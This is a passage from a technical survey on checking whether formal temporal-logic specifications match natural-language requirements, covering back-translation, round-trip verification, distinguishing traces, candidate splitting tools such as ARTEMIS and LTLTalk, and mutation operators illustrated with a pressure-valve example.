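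For temporal logic, translating the formula back into English and judging it directly have worked about equally well. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate formulas into English, then scored how well the result agreed with the original instruction on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. They evaluated the score by the probability that it ranks a random wrong formula as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing. Back-translation got 0.634 for STL, and a judge that looked at the formula directly got 0.630. For SpaTiaL, a logic that also describes the positions of objects, the results were 0.871 and 0.892. Neither method was much better than guessing for STL, which is the closer of the two logics to the valve example.

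### Matching phrases to parts of the formula

A reader comparing two whole sentences has to find the differences unaided. The tool *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) breaks the comparison into smaller pieces. A language model writes an LTL formula and lists which phrase of the requirement each part of the formula comes from. The user can correct any of these pairs, and the model then rewrites the formula with the corrections.

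For the requirement "Whenever a holds, b holds as well", the tool produced G(a ∧ b), which means that both always hold. The user could see that "b holds as well" had become part of an "and", and change it to "→ b". Another requirement was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The tool translated this as b holding exactly two steps later. The expert who wrote it had meant that b holds now or at the next step, which hardly anyone would guess from the words, so comparing the texts could not have settled the meaning without the expert.

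Five experts contributed 36 requirements that they expected to be difficult. Codex, a language model from 2022, formalized 16 of them correctly (44.4%) at the first attempt. After corrections, the total rose to 31 (86.1%), and each repair took about two rounds. Current models would presumably start much higher. The result is better evidence about repair than about detection, because the researchers made the corrections themselves and already knew which formula each expert had intended. An engineer with only her requirement would first have to notice the error.

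Matching the requirement to the formula works best when some part has no counterpart. The formula may be too weak if that part is in the requirement, or too strong if it is in the formula. But D would pass this test, because "when" corresponds to the arrow, "the pressure exceeds the limit" to p, and "the valve shall open" to F v, with nothing left over on either side. The word "always" isn't in the requirement, so the missing G leaves no phrase unmatched.

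*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) combines matching with back-translation. Its tool, Monty, formalizes statements about what a Java method should do. A language model describes each candidate formula in English, then checks whether every clause of the requirement appears in the description and vice versa. It scores the match from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (perfect match). Monty averages eight scores and rejects candidates that average below 0.6.

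They illustrate this with a method that inserts an element into a list at a given position. After an insertion at a valid index, the list must hold the new element at that index. One candidate covered only positions below the length of the old list, so it left out insertion at the end. The description made this omission visible, and the candidate scored 0.525. Another candidate scored a perfect 1 but crashed when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for "no object". Its description ended with "the element at that index equals the inserted element", which matches the requirement exactly. The crash came from how Java's comparison treats null, which the English word "equals" doesn't convey. Monty found this fault by running the candidate on test inputs.

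In a comparison across four datasets, the clause-by-clause score ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one with probability 0.659, compared with 0.622 for a judge that looked at the formula directly and 0.610 for plain back-translation. Without the surrounding documentation, this probability fell to 0.618 for the clause-by-clause method, so most of its small advantage came from context. Liu and colleagues first tried a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, but found it too sensitive to differences in phrasing.

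Monty as a whole did better. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model, the share of returned formulas that were correct rose from 75% to 91.6% on the main dataset. With GPT-5.5 it rose from 88.5% to 95.6% on a subset of the data, and with Claude Opus 4.8 from 90.6% to 92.6%. But Monty also runs tests and, when two candidates remain, asks a simulated user to judge an example, so back-translation accounts for only part of the improvement. Most of the requirements were descriptions that Claude had written from the correct formulas, and these may be unusually easy to match.

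### The round trip

Comparing two English texts requires judgement, but comparing two formulas is a job for a solver. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use this to avoid relying on a judge. Their method has four steps:

1. A model formalizes the requirement r as φ.
2. The model translates φ back into English, as r′.
3. The model formalizes r′ as φ′.
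4. A solver searches for a situation in which φ and φ′ differ. If there is none, they are equivalent and the test passes.

Each translation is a separate call with no memory of the others. Both formulas use a fixed vocabulary because the solver would otherwise treat two names for the same thing as unrelated symbols.

The requirement is used only in step 1, so φ′ depends on φ alone. If the translations in steps 2 and 3 are perfect, the test passes however badly φ misstates the requirement. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a condition that the model drops in step 1. The back-translation and φ′ then omit it too, so the solver finds no difference between φ and φ′.

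In the valve example, the round trip catches the wrong formula, D, only if the back-translation is bad. Suppose the model writes D and translates it carefully, as "If the pressure is above the limit at the first step …". Formalizing this sentence gives D again, so the test passes. If the model instead translates D loosely, as "When the pressure is high, the valve opens", formalizing the sentence might give B. The solver would then find that B and D differ on trace 4, and the test would fail. An engineer who reads the careful translation, unlike the solver, can see the error at once.

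The test can still provide indirect evidence, because a requirement that is hard to formalize correctly is probably also hard to preserve through two more translations. Amrollahi and colleagues tried the test on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed at first. When a rule failed, a model tried to identify the faulty translation and redid it, up to three times. After these repairs, 79% to 86% passed when each model diagnosed its own failures, and 91% and 95% passed when Claude diagnosed GPT's.

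They then used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation, and counted a rule as drifted if the two texts seemed contradictory or unrelated. Rules that failed the round trip after repair had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. But about 15% of the passing rules had drifted, both before and after the repairs. The measure is noisy because the model often mistook a wordier text for a stricter one.

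One of the researchers, who did not know the test results, checked the formulas more directly by comparing 25 rules with their formalizations. The researcher found minor faults in the formalizations of one of the 14 rules that had passed and three of the 11 that had failed. The other eight rules that failed had been formalized faithfully. Faults were more common among the rules that failed, as expected if the test works, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. None of the 25 formalizations was seriously wrong, so the evaluation can't show whether the round trip catches serious errors.

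Many failures appear to be false alarms caused by the later translations. Claude, diagnosing its own failures, attributed only a quarter of those for the traffic rules and a third of those for the wildlife rules to the original formalization. Exceptions were a particular problem. When a rule lifted a duty under some condition, the back-translation sometimes turned the exception into a positive statement, and the next formalization then had the opposite meaning. The 26 rules that no repair method could fix included some with exceptions, some that mixed "and" with "or", and some with a limit that depended on something else.

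### What a human reader can get from it

Nearly all of these results come from models that compare texts, and people may have different weaknesses. In claimcheck's benchmark, the single-call judges disputed too many correct formalizations, and back-translation helped mainly by making them dispute less often. The people in Siu and colleagues' game instead approved too many rules that were too weak, so a method that makes the judge more accepting might not help them.

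English rules did not help those players significantly, but comparing two sentences is easier than their task. An engineer reading the careful version of D only has to notice that she did not write "at the first step", which most people could probably do easily.

Little research has tested whether people notice the error when they read a back-translation. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, taught students LTL and had them interpret formulas with and without descriptions by a language model, then used the results to improve the descriptions. Kung, Punuru and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL*, studied how students use such explanations while translating LTL into English. Both studies concern how well students understand a formula. An experiment closer to validation would give experts their own requirements, each with a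 back-translation of a right or wrong formula, and count how many of the wrong formulas they caught.

Until someone runs that experiment, it seems reasonable to keep the requirement from whoever writes the back-translation, whether a person or a model, since claimcheck's translator hid more errors when it saw the requirement. It also seems reasonable to test the wording on readers. A back-translation that used HanforPL's phrase "once R becomes satisfied" would be correct by definition but still mislead most people.

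Even with a perfect back-translation, the engineer has to work out what follows from it. All four candidate formulas for the valve allow it to stay open permanently, but a plain-language translation of them won't include this. If she would reject such a valve, she has to think of the case herself. Monty's null fault was similar because the description looked right and only a concrete input revealed the problem.

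Plain language may be more useful for describing the difference between two formulas than for describing one. *The Power of Reframing Using LLMs in Synthesizing RV Monitors* presents a tool that lets users define new temporal operators in ordinary language. A language model rewords the definition in several ways and writes code for each version, and the tool searches for traces on which the versions give different results. It then describes the alternatives in words so that the user can choose. For A and B, the description might be: "The pressure rises, and the valve opens two steps later. Is that acceptable?" The engineer can answer this without reading any logic or having to notice what a paraphrase has left out.

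## How are examples found that separate one reading from another?

Software can find questions like the one about a valve that opens two steps late, because it only has to compare formulas with each other, not with what the engineer meant. The formulas might be a language model's several attempts at formalizing the requirement, or mutants (slightly altered copies) of a single formula.

### Searching for a difference

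For two candidates φ1 and φ2, a solver looks for a trace that satisfies

(φ1 ∧ ¬φ2) ∨ (¬φ1 ∧ φ2)

If a trace satisfies (φ1 ∧ ¬φ2) ∨ (¬φ1 ∧ φ2), one candidate allows it and the other forbids it, so the trace distinguishes them. Whether the expert accepts or rejects the trace, her answer rules out at least one candidate.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe how to do this search for LTL on finite traces. For candidates A, G(p → v), and B, G(p → F v), a program can turn each formula into a simple machine that reads a trace one state at a time. The machine for A rejects the trace if the valve is ever shut at a high-pressure step. The machine for B records whether any high-pressure step still requires the valve to open, and accepts the trace if none does at the end. The program runs both machines on every trace of one step,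 then two steps, and so on until one machine accepts a trace that the other rejects.

No one-step example separates the two readings, since both machines reject {p} and accept the other three possibilities. The two-step example {p} {v} does, because A forbids it and B allows it. Searching in order of length gives the shortest example, which is usually the easiest to judge. The search always ends, because the two machines can be in only finitely many combinations of states. If the program covers them all without finding a disagreement, the formulas are equivalent, and it can drop one without asking the expert. The number of combinations can be enormous for long formulas, but the search usually stops early.

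The program can also skip traces that the real system could never produce. For example, if the pressure could exceed the limit only at start-up, B and D would agree on every possible trace, and the engineer would not need to choose between them.

### Two answers for four candidates

The four candidate readings of the valve requirement were A (the valve opens at the same step as the high pressure), B (it opens at that step or later), C (it opens at the next step) and D (like B, but only for pressure that is high at the first step). The engineer chooses among them by answering two questions, and the second question depends on the answer to the first.

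| Question | Trace | If she accepts it | If she rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | {p} {} {v} {} … | B or D | A or C |
| Second, after accepting | {} {p} {} {} … | D | B |
| Second, after rejecting | {p,v} {} {} {} … | A | C |

An engineer who accepts the delay in the first trace will almost certainly reject the next trace, in which the valve never opens, and this rejection rules out D.

These traces work well because the program chose them by comparing all four candidates at once. Suppose it had instead compared them in pairs, first using the short trace {p} {v} {} … to separate A from B. C and D also allow this trace, so accepting it removes only A. The program might then use {p,v} {} {} … to separate B from C. D also allows this trace, so accepting it removes only C, and the program needs a third question to separate B from D. Someone who meant B or D would have answered three questions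 instead of two.

### Questions about pairs

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) describes LTLTalk, a tool for people who don't know LTL to instruct a simulated robot. The user types a command such as "take one red item from (7,4)" and steers the robot through one example. LTLTalk then proposes formulas that fit both the command and the example, and asks the user about them in pairs. It assumes that the user would have stopped as soon as the task was complete, so it treats any shortened version of the demonstration that ends early as a failure. It also assumes that the user didn't pick up more than the task required.

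For this command, the candidates included taking one red item, taking one item of any colour, taking every red item, and crossing a wet tile before taking the red items. LTLTalk first showed the robot taking a green triangle from that square. The user rejected this, which ruled out "any colour". LTLTalk then showed the robot taking one of two red items from a square without having crossed water. The user accepted this, which ruled out "every red item" and the wet tile, leaving the correct candidate, taking one red item. For each question, LTLTalk takes its two highest-ranked candidates and looks for a short trace in a simple world, with as few objects and obstacles as possible.

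Gavran and colleagues ran the tool five times on each of ten tasks, with five candidate formulas per run. The right formula was among the candidates in 38 of the 50 runs, and the tool identified it in all 38. It asked 2.4 questions on average. Without any questions, the top-ranked candidate was right in only 15 runs.

In most of the other runs, the right formula was longer than LTLTalk's size limit. Raising the limit fixed one of the two affected tasks. The other task was to get one item from each of two places, and Gavran and colleagues found that LTLTalk still produced a shorter formula that required visiting the places in a particular order. The demonstration fitted this formula because a robot has to visit one place first. With a second demonstration, LTLTalk found the right formula.

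When candidates are compared in pairs, each answer removes at least one but may remove no more, so n candidates can take up to n − 1 answers. Five candidates take at most four answers, but language models can propose far more than five candidates. In *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024), GPT-4 produced over 100,000 different formulas from the description of one component of a chip's communication protocol.

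### Splitting the candidates evenly

A better method is to look for a trace that about half of the remaining candidates allow. For a trace t, let a(t) be the number of candidates that allow it and f(t) the number that forbid it. Accepting t removes f(t) candidates and rejecting it removes a(t), so the program picks the trace that maximizes the smaller of these two numbers. If every trace splits the candidates in half, n candidates take about log2 n answers, which is 10 for a thousand candidates and 17 for a hundred thousand. No method based on yes-or-no answers can guarantee fewer, since k answers have only 2^k possible outcomes.

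How evenly an example can split the candidates depends on how they are related. Suppose eight candidates require the valve to open within one step, two steps, and so on up to eight. A trace in which it opens after five steps satisfies four of them, and continuing to halve the remaining candidates finds the right one in three answers in total.

Now suppose that the requirement concerns start-up, and that under the eight candidates the valve first opens exactly one step after start-up, exactly two steps after, and so on. No trace satisfies more than one candidate, so each trace tests only one. A "yes" identifies the right candidate, but a "no" removes only one, so the engineer may have to answer seven questions. Starting with the most likely delay reduces the average number of questions but not the maximum.

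It would be quicker to ask the expert for the number. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) did this in *Plenty to FRET About*, when they formalized 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. They used their expert's experience with such robots to define "timely" as 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. They spent a total of about ten hours discussing unclear requirements with the expert.

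### ARTEMIS

The tool ARTEMIS combines even splitting with two other ways to reduce the expert's work. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Automating Requirements Formalization* with a requirement for an aircraft's autopilot. When sensor readings exceed their limits, the autopilot must "latch" a pull-up, provided the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed.

First, a language model translates the requirement into structured English instead of LTL. Most of the experiments used FRETish, the language of a NASA tool called FRET. A FRETish sentence has separate fields for when the requirement applies, what triggers it, how soon the system must respond and what the response is. Fixed rules then turn the sentence into LTL. Because the rules supply operators such as G, the model is less likely to leave one out and produce a formula like D.

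The model also splits the requirement into parts and proposes several versions of each. "Exceeding sensor limits" might become "upon limit", which triggers a response when the limit is first exceeded, or "whenever limit", which triggers one at every step above the limit. "Shall latch an autopilot pullup" had nine versions, including "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually". The user confirms that the parts cover the whole requirement, then judges traces for one part at a time.

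To show traces for one part, ARTEMIS needs a formula for that part alone. One full candidate is G(¬fail ∧ limit → X pullup). If nothing has failed at the first step and the limit is exceeded only at that step, the full formula holds exactly when X pullup does. ARTEMIS can therefore use X pullup to represent "at next point" and show the user a trace that mentions only the pull-up. These traces can't separate two versions of a part that have the same short formula. For the valve, B and D both reduce to F v when the pressure is high only at the first step, so a tool that considered only this situation would miss the difference.

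Finally, ARTEMIS looks for traces that split the candidates evenly. A trace allows some candidates and forbids the others, which gives 2^n possible combinations for n candidates, though many cannot occur. Of the 16 combinations for the four valve candidates, only 6 can occur, because A and C each imply B, and B implies D. Only one of the six is an even split, in which B and D allow the trace and A and C forbid it. ARTEMIS works out such relations first and searches larger sets in groups of at most ten. For the nine versions of the pull-up, it reached the right one in three answers, whereas comparing pairs could have taken eight.

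Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from five sources. A language model proposed ten candidate formulas for each requirement, and the researchers counted a success if at least one was equivalent to a formula experts considered acceptable. They compared ARTEMIS with other ways of prompting or training a language model to write formulas, including nl2spec. The last two columns show ARTEMIS's success rate divided by that of the best alternative.

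| Source of requirements | Number | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical ventilator | 121 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Robots in the nuclear industry | 46 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
| Lockheed Martin aircraft control | 15 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| DeepSTL (driving, robotics, electronics) | 14 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Thales indoor positioning system | 22 | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| All | 218 | 1.57 | 1.43 |

The advantage was larger for long formulas. On the longer robotics formulas, GPT-4.1 succeeded 38% of the time with ARTEMIS and never with any of the alternatives. But the comparison somewhat favours structured English, because every requirement had an acceptable formula that could be expressed in it. For each dataset, the comparison also used the structured language in which experts had written the acceptable formulas. Both language models date from 2025, and the advantage may be smaller for newer ones.

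When ARTEMIS and LTLTalk started from the same candidates, LTLTalk needed questions about as many as 93 traces for a requirement, while ARTEMIS never needed more than 11. The average difference was much smaller, with ARTEMIS using 1.74 times fewer traces overall and 2.52 times fewer when there were more than ten candidates. Its traces also had 1.4 times fewer variables on average, though they were slightly longer. ARTEMIS took more computing time to find them, averaging 19 seconds to LTLTalk's 7, with a maximum of about 40 minutes to LTLTalk's 5.

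These counts are better evidence for even splitting than the accompanying theoretical argument. Mendoza and colleagues show that, as the number of candidates grows, the share of all possible sets that can't be split almost evenly approaches zero. But a language model's candidates are readings of one sentence rather than a random selection, so many of them imply or exclude one another.

### A simulated expert

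In the ARTEMIS experiment, software answered each question in place of a person, by checking the trace against a formula that experts had already written. The results therefore show how many questions a perfectly consistent expert would have to answer, but not how often a real expert would answer correctly.

One wrong answer can remove the right formula for good. If an engineer judged each trace correctly 95% of the time, and her mistakes were independent, she would have only a 57% chance of answering eleven questions correctly. Asking fewer questions reduces this risk, but an efficient search also leaves few later answers that might reveal a mistake.

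The experiment also added the experts' own formulas to the candidates, so that there was always an acceptable formula to find. Without these additions, Gemini had failed to produce any acceptable formula within 1,000 attempts for 31 of the 218 requirements (14%). The failure rate may be higher for an individual engineer, because any formula the experts accepted counted as a success, even if it was not the one she meant. Experts accepted as many as 64 different formulas for a single ventilator requirement.

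### When every candidate is wrong

The questions can end with a wrong formula if the right one is not among the candidates, as happened with the expert who meant "when and only when". Her answers won't reveal this, because each question shows a trace that one remaining candidate allows and another forbids, so at least one candidate always fits her answer.

Roy and Huang reduce this danger by starting with every formula up to a certain length instead of a model's guesses. In their experiments, a program again simulated the expert, first labelling ten random traces as acceptable or not according to a known target formula. The method then discarded every formula that disagreed with a label and asked further questions to separate the rest. With up to 5.1 million candidates, it found all 36 targets when it compared all the remaining formulas. It needed 6.2 further answers on average when any trace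 was possible, and 2.5 when the traces had to fit a simulated environment. However, the targets were short, and Roy and Huang assumed that each target's length was known to within one symbol.

The method can also ask the expert to explain in words what is wrong. In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before picking up another. When the program was given only the hint that a delivery must follow a pickup, it searched first among formulas that require this and needed 16 labelled traces instead of 20. Across the experiments, correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. An incorrect hint does little harm if the program uses it only to decide which formulas to try first, but it can lead to the wrong formula if the program uses it to rule some out.

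Once one formula is left, Roy and Huang suggest testing it on new random traces. If the formula is wrong on a share ε of traces, the chance that P random traces all miss the fault is (1 − ε)^P, which is at most e^(−εP). So if the expert agrees with the formula on all P traces, ε is at most ln(1/δ)/P with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 60 traces limit ε to 5%, and 300 limit it to 1%. The expert has to judge far more traces for this test than for the search. The test also bounds only how often the formula is wrong on random traces, so it may miss a dangerous fault that appears only in situations those traces rarely contain.

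### Simulating a single formula

When there is only one candidate, an engineer can explore it by simulation. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues describe a tool for this in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*. In FRET, the engineer writes a requirement in FRETish and sees each signal drawn as a line over time. She can switch a signal on or off at any step, and a model checker recomputes whether the requirement holds.

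This can expose surprises in the structured English itself. In FRETish, "when the pressure is high" refers to the step at which the pressure becomes high, or to the first step if it is high from the start. If she writes that the valve shall then open immediately, she can keep the pressure high for three steps, shut the valve after the first, and see that the requirement still holds. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) introduced "whenever" to FRET for conditions that apply at every step. It also quotes a FRET user who found the simulator "very helpful" for understanding such subtleties of conditions and modes.

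But the engineer has to choose what to simulate. If she tests candidate D by raising the pressure at the first step, it behaves just like B. She would have to think of raising the pressure later to see the difference, whereas a program comparing B with D would find that trace automatically.

Software can also generate traces from a single set of requirements. In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues used FRET to specify how an aircraft should change from flying on its wings to hovering on its rotors. The software checked that some system could satisfy the requirements, then displayed an example of permitted behaviour in which the aircraft skipped the two modes between wings and rotors. The requirements were too weak because they stated when each change of mode should happen but not that the mode should otherwise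 stay the same.

Later, Pressburger and colleagues added wind of up to 30 knots and expected hovering to become impossible, because the wind could keep the aircraft moving too fast over the ground. The software found that hovering was still possible if the aircraft flew backwards to cancel the wind. The team then added a requirement that airspeed never be negative. Comparing candidate readings of the existing requirements might never have produced this example, because the fault was a missing requirement.

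## Where do the alternative readings come from?

A program that compares candidates can show an expert only the differences between those candidates, so it needs a good set to start from. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues describe PICK, a tool that compares candidate formulas by showing people examples. They list four ways to get the candidates: asking several language models, asking one model several times, making arbitrary small changes to a formula, or making changes that match mistakes people often make.

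### Asking a model more than once

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same requirement can produce a different formula each time. But these formulas don't always cover every reading of an ambiguous requirement. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tested models on requirements about what groups of agents can achieve. A sentence like "the two robots can reach the exit" might mean that each can do it alone or that they can do it together. Even after extra training for the task, the models often merged two such readings into one formula or gave only one of them.

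Asking a language model for every reading of a sentence can miss some. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT to list all the readings of five ambiguous sentences. It found every reading for three sentences, four out of five for another, and neither of the two for the last. Three of the 14 formulas it gave matched no reading the researchers had identified, mostly because it attached a condition to the wrong time. Their own method finds the different ways to parse a sentence and writes a formula for each. This is more systematic, but it can't find ambiguities that don't come from grammar, such as whether "when" means "only when".

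A model may also make the same mistake every time. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, formalized only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. In one of the incorrect ones, it treated "unless" as "not" and left out the U that the requirement needed. If a model always treats "unless" this way, further samples will not produce the right formula.

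### Changing a formula on purpose

The alternative is to start from one formula and mutate it. Programmers first mutated programs, to see whether their tests would detect the change. Mutating specifications is also an old idea. *FORMT* (2010) proposes new mutation operators for logic (rules that each make one kind of change) and compares them with a set from 2000. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) describes a program that randomly mutates LTL formulas to search for a version that some system could satisfy. More recently, *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) used mutants to audit specifications written by language models.

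Arbitrary changes produce many formulas that nobody would mean. Prasad and colleagues illustrate this in their paper on the LTL tutor, using a formula with the same form as B, G(p → F v). Replacing its arrow with "and" gives G(p ∧ F v), which requires the pressure to be above the limit at all times. They call this a syntactic mutant, because the change is based only on the symbols. The tutor instead uses rules that each represent a known misconception, such as assuming an unstated "always". Someone who misunderstands an operator will probably misunderstand it wherever it occurs, so a program can apply such a rule throughout a formula to produce a semantic mutant.

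The table lists some useful operators for temporal formulas. Several come from the tutor, sometimes with the direction reversed, and others capture ambiguities in ordinary English. F[0,2] x means that x holds now or at one of the next two steps.

| Change | From | To | English misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "always" | G x | x | "When" describes a single occasion. |
| Drop "eventually" | F x | x | "Shall open" means "is open at that moment". |
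| Replace "eventually" with "next" | F x | X x | "Then" means "at the next step". |
| Replace "always" with "eventually" | G x | F x | "At any time" means "at some time". |
| Drop "next" | x ∧ X y | x ∧ y | "And" already means "and then". |
| Shift a bound | F[0,2] x | F[0,1] x | "Within two steps" counts the present step as the first. |
| Change strictness | pressure > 8 | pressure ≥ 8 | "Exceeds 8 bar" includes exactly 8 bar. |
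| Reverse an implication | x → y | y → x | "Only if" means "if". |
| Make an implication two-way | x → y | x ↔ y | "When" means "when and only when". |
| Weaken "until" | x U y | (x U y) ∨ G x | "Until y" doesn't promise that y will happen. |
| Make "until" exclusive | x U y | x U (¬x ∧ y) | "Until y" means that x stops when y starts. |
| Respond only to a change | G(x → y) | (x → y) ∧ G((¬x ∧ X x) → X y) | "When" refers only to the moment x becomes true. |

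A single change to B produces each of the other valve candidates. Deleting the F gives A, G(p → v). Replacing the F with X gives C, G(p → X v). Deleting the G gives D, p → F v.

The tutor's rules would produce A and D but not C. They include replacing X with F, but not F with X. That rule is probably missing because the tutor's catalogue records misunderstandings of LTL, while C comes from a reasonable understanding of the English word "when". A set of operators for checking requirements should cover both.

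Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, suggests that habits from English also explain many apparent misunderstandings of LTL. "The door will open when you approach" can describe one occasion or every occasion, and listeners usually work out which from context. People also hear "and" as "and then". Asked to formalize "the red light is on in exactly one state", one researcher wrote (¬r) U (r ∧ G ¬r). No trace satisfies this formula, because it requires red to be on and off at the same step, but it would be correct if ∧ meant "and then". Gordon linked such habits to 12 of 25 student mistakes and 12 of 15 expert mistakes in data from Greenman and colleagues. But Gordon classified the mistakes alone, and some may have been random slips that happened to fit.

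### Which mutants are worth keeping?

As with other candidates, a solver can detect equivalent mutants so the program can discard them, but this takes time. An earlier version of the tool in *Mutation-driven Test Case Generation Using Short-lived Concurrent Mutants* (2016), which mutated models of software, spent 60% of its computing time on equivalent mutants. The delay should matter less for single LTL requirements, which are usually short. PICK treats equivalent candidates as one when choosing examples but keeps all their texts, since the user may find one easier to read.

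The check also reveals a problem with one of the tutor's rules, which is meant to represent the belief that "until y" doesn't require y. The rule changes x U y to (x U y) ∧ F y, but U already requires y, so the two formulas are equivalent and the solver will always discard the mutant. Greenman and colleagues give the same pair as an example of how a correct answer can hide a misconception, since a person might add F y because they think U doesn't require y. Asking an expert whether y must happen requires the weaker formula in the table, (x U y) ∨ G x.

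For each remaining mutant, the solver can search separately for a trace that only the original allows and a trace that only the mutant allows. The mutant is tighter than the original if only the first search succeeds, and looser if only the second does.

| Mutant of B | Only B allows | Only the mutant allows | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, G(p → v) | {p} {v} {} … | none | tightens |
| C, G(p → X v) | {p,v} {} {} … | none | tightens |
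| D, p → F v | none | {} {p} {} … | loosens |
| G(F v → p) | {v} {} {} … | {p} {} {} … | both |

This shows the expert what her answer implies. If she started with B, rejecting the trace from the first row means B is too weak, and accepting the trace in which the valve never responds means B is too strong.

Deleting an operator can loosen or tighten a formula, depending on where the operator appears. Deleting the G loosens B but tightens (G p) → F v. With the G, the second formula applies only if the pressure stays high forever, while p → F v applies whenever the pressure is high at the first step. Running the searches is therefore safer than labeling each operator in advance as loosening or tightening.

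### The valve that is always open

A set of candidates can also share an omission. All four valve candidates, for example, allow a valve that never shuts, so comparing them can't prompt anyone to ask whether the valve may be open at normal pressure.

An expert who meant "only then" would reject {p} {} {v} {} … because the valve is open at normal pressure. But the program would interpret her rejection as meaning that the valve opened too late, and would keep A and C. Her answer contains the missing information, but none of the candidates can represent it.

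Reversing the implication in A gives G(v → p), which requires the pressure to be high whenever the valve is open. Adding this to A gives a fifth candidate, G(p → v) ∧ G(v → p). A allows {v} {} {} … but the new candidate forbids it, so the program can ask the expert whether the valve may be open while the pressure is normal. If the expert says no, A, B, C and D are all too weak.

Combining formulas like this requires some care. If we add G(v → p) to C, high pressure requires an open valve at the next step, which in turn requires high pressure at that step, and so on. Once the pressure had risen, it could never fall. The version of "only then" that fits C is G(X v → p), which allows the valve to be open at a step only if the pressure was high one step earlier. (It leaves the very first step unconstrained.)

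A mutant can still lead to a good question even if nobody would mean it. Making the implication in B two-way gives G(p ↔ F v), which requires the pressure to be high at every step before the valve opens. This requirement is strange, but it also forbids {v} {} {} …, so comparing it with B would raise the missing question. There is good reason to avoid strange formulas in the tutor, where the wrong answers have to be ones that learners might choose. There is less reason to avoid them in a validation tool, although the expert may have to answer another question for each extra candidate.

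PICK can also introduce examples that its candidates would not produce. A language model can suggest some, and the user can edit the examples or add her own. If her answers rule out every candidate, she can reword the requirement, and PICK applies her earlier answers to the new candidates. These features help if she happens to think of a valve that is stuck open, or if the model happens to suggest one.

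### Learning mutations from people's mistakes

Even experienced teachers find it hard to predict what others will misunderstand. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2024) studied this in a programming course at a US university, where students wrote examples of what a program should do before writing the program. A student who thinks the median is the middle number of a list, even when the list is unsorted, might write that the median of [1, 3, 2] is 3. Software checked the examples against a correct program, then against mutants, which are deliberately incorrect versions of the program, to see whether the examples ruled out common misunderstandings.

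Course staff had originally written these mutants by hand. Prasad and colleagues instead selected them using wrong examples from students in 2020. For each assignment, they listed what a correct solution must do and wrote programs that each broke one of these conditions. They ran every wrong example on the faulty programs, grouped the examples by which programs agreed with them, and chose five or six mutants, mostly from the largest groups. One mutant treated "A" and "a" as different words. They called the chosen programs conceptual mutants because each was meant to represent a misunderstanding of the problem rather than an arbitrary bug.

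They then measured how many of the students' wrong examples agreed with only one or two mutants, because such a match would suggest what the student had misunderstood.

| Assignment | Staff's mutants, 2020 | Staff's mutants, 2021 | Conceptual mutants, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing documents | 2.4% | 2.3% | 23.9% |
| Recommending books | 0% | 5.7% | 10.6% |
| Searching a file system | 4.3% | 4.7% | 11.7% |

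These figures are better than they look because about 70% of the wrong examples were typos or other slips that no mutant could explain. The comparison is between students from different years, so some of the change may have other causes. Students in 2020 also used an extra tool that prevented many of the usual mistakes on the book assignment. But the improvement over 2021 was large for all three assignments. People also wrote the faulty programs that the new method chose from, so knowing which mistakes are common seems harder than imagining possible ones.

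The LTL tutor applies this idea to formulas and automates it. It generates a random formula with at most four propositions, favouring operators that the learner has had trouble with, and describes it in English. The learner then picks the formula that matches the description from a list that includes semantic mutants. After a wrong choice, the tutor shows how the chosen formula is related to the correct one and gives a trace that distinguishes them. Once a learner has made at least five mistakes, it explains the misconception that best fits those mistakes.

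Confusion about which steps an operator covers, such as treating (G x) U y like x U y, was the third most common kind of mistake in the tutor's data, accounting for 19% of the 530 wrong answers. But learners can choose only from the mistakes in the catalogue, so the data don't measure how often people make other mistakes. Prasad and colleagues suggest adding some syntactic mutants to see whether people unexpectedly choose them.

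The same rules can also provide candidates for validation. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues) describes a version of PICK in which a language model writes a formula and a program then mutates it according to the known misconceptions.

### How closely do mutants resemble real mistakes?

In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) tested this on formulas written by master's students learning Alloy, a modelling language that includes temporal operators. The students had translated English sentences into logic on a website that compared each answer with a hidden correct one. Jovanovic and Sullivan made every possible single mutation to each faulty formula and checked whether any result was equivalent to the correct answer.

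| Faulty formulas | Repaired by a single mutation |
|---|---|
| All | 10.9% |
| Temporal formulas | 19.7% |
| Too strong only | 18.3% |
| Too weak only | 15.5% |
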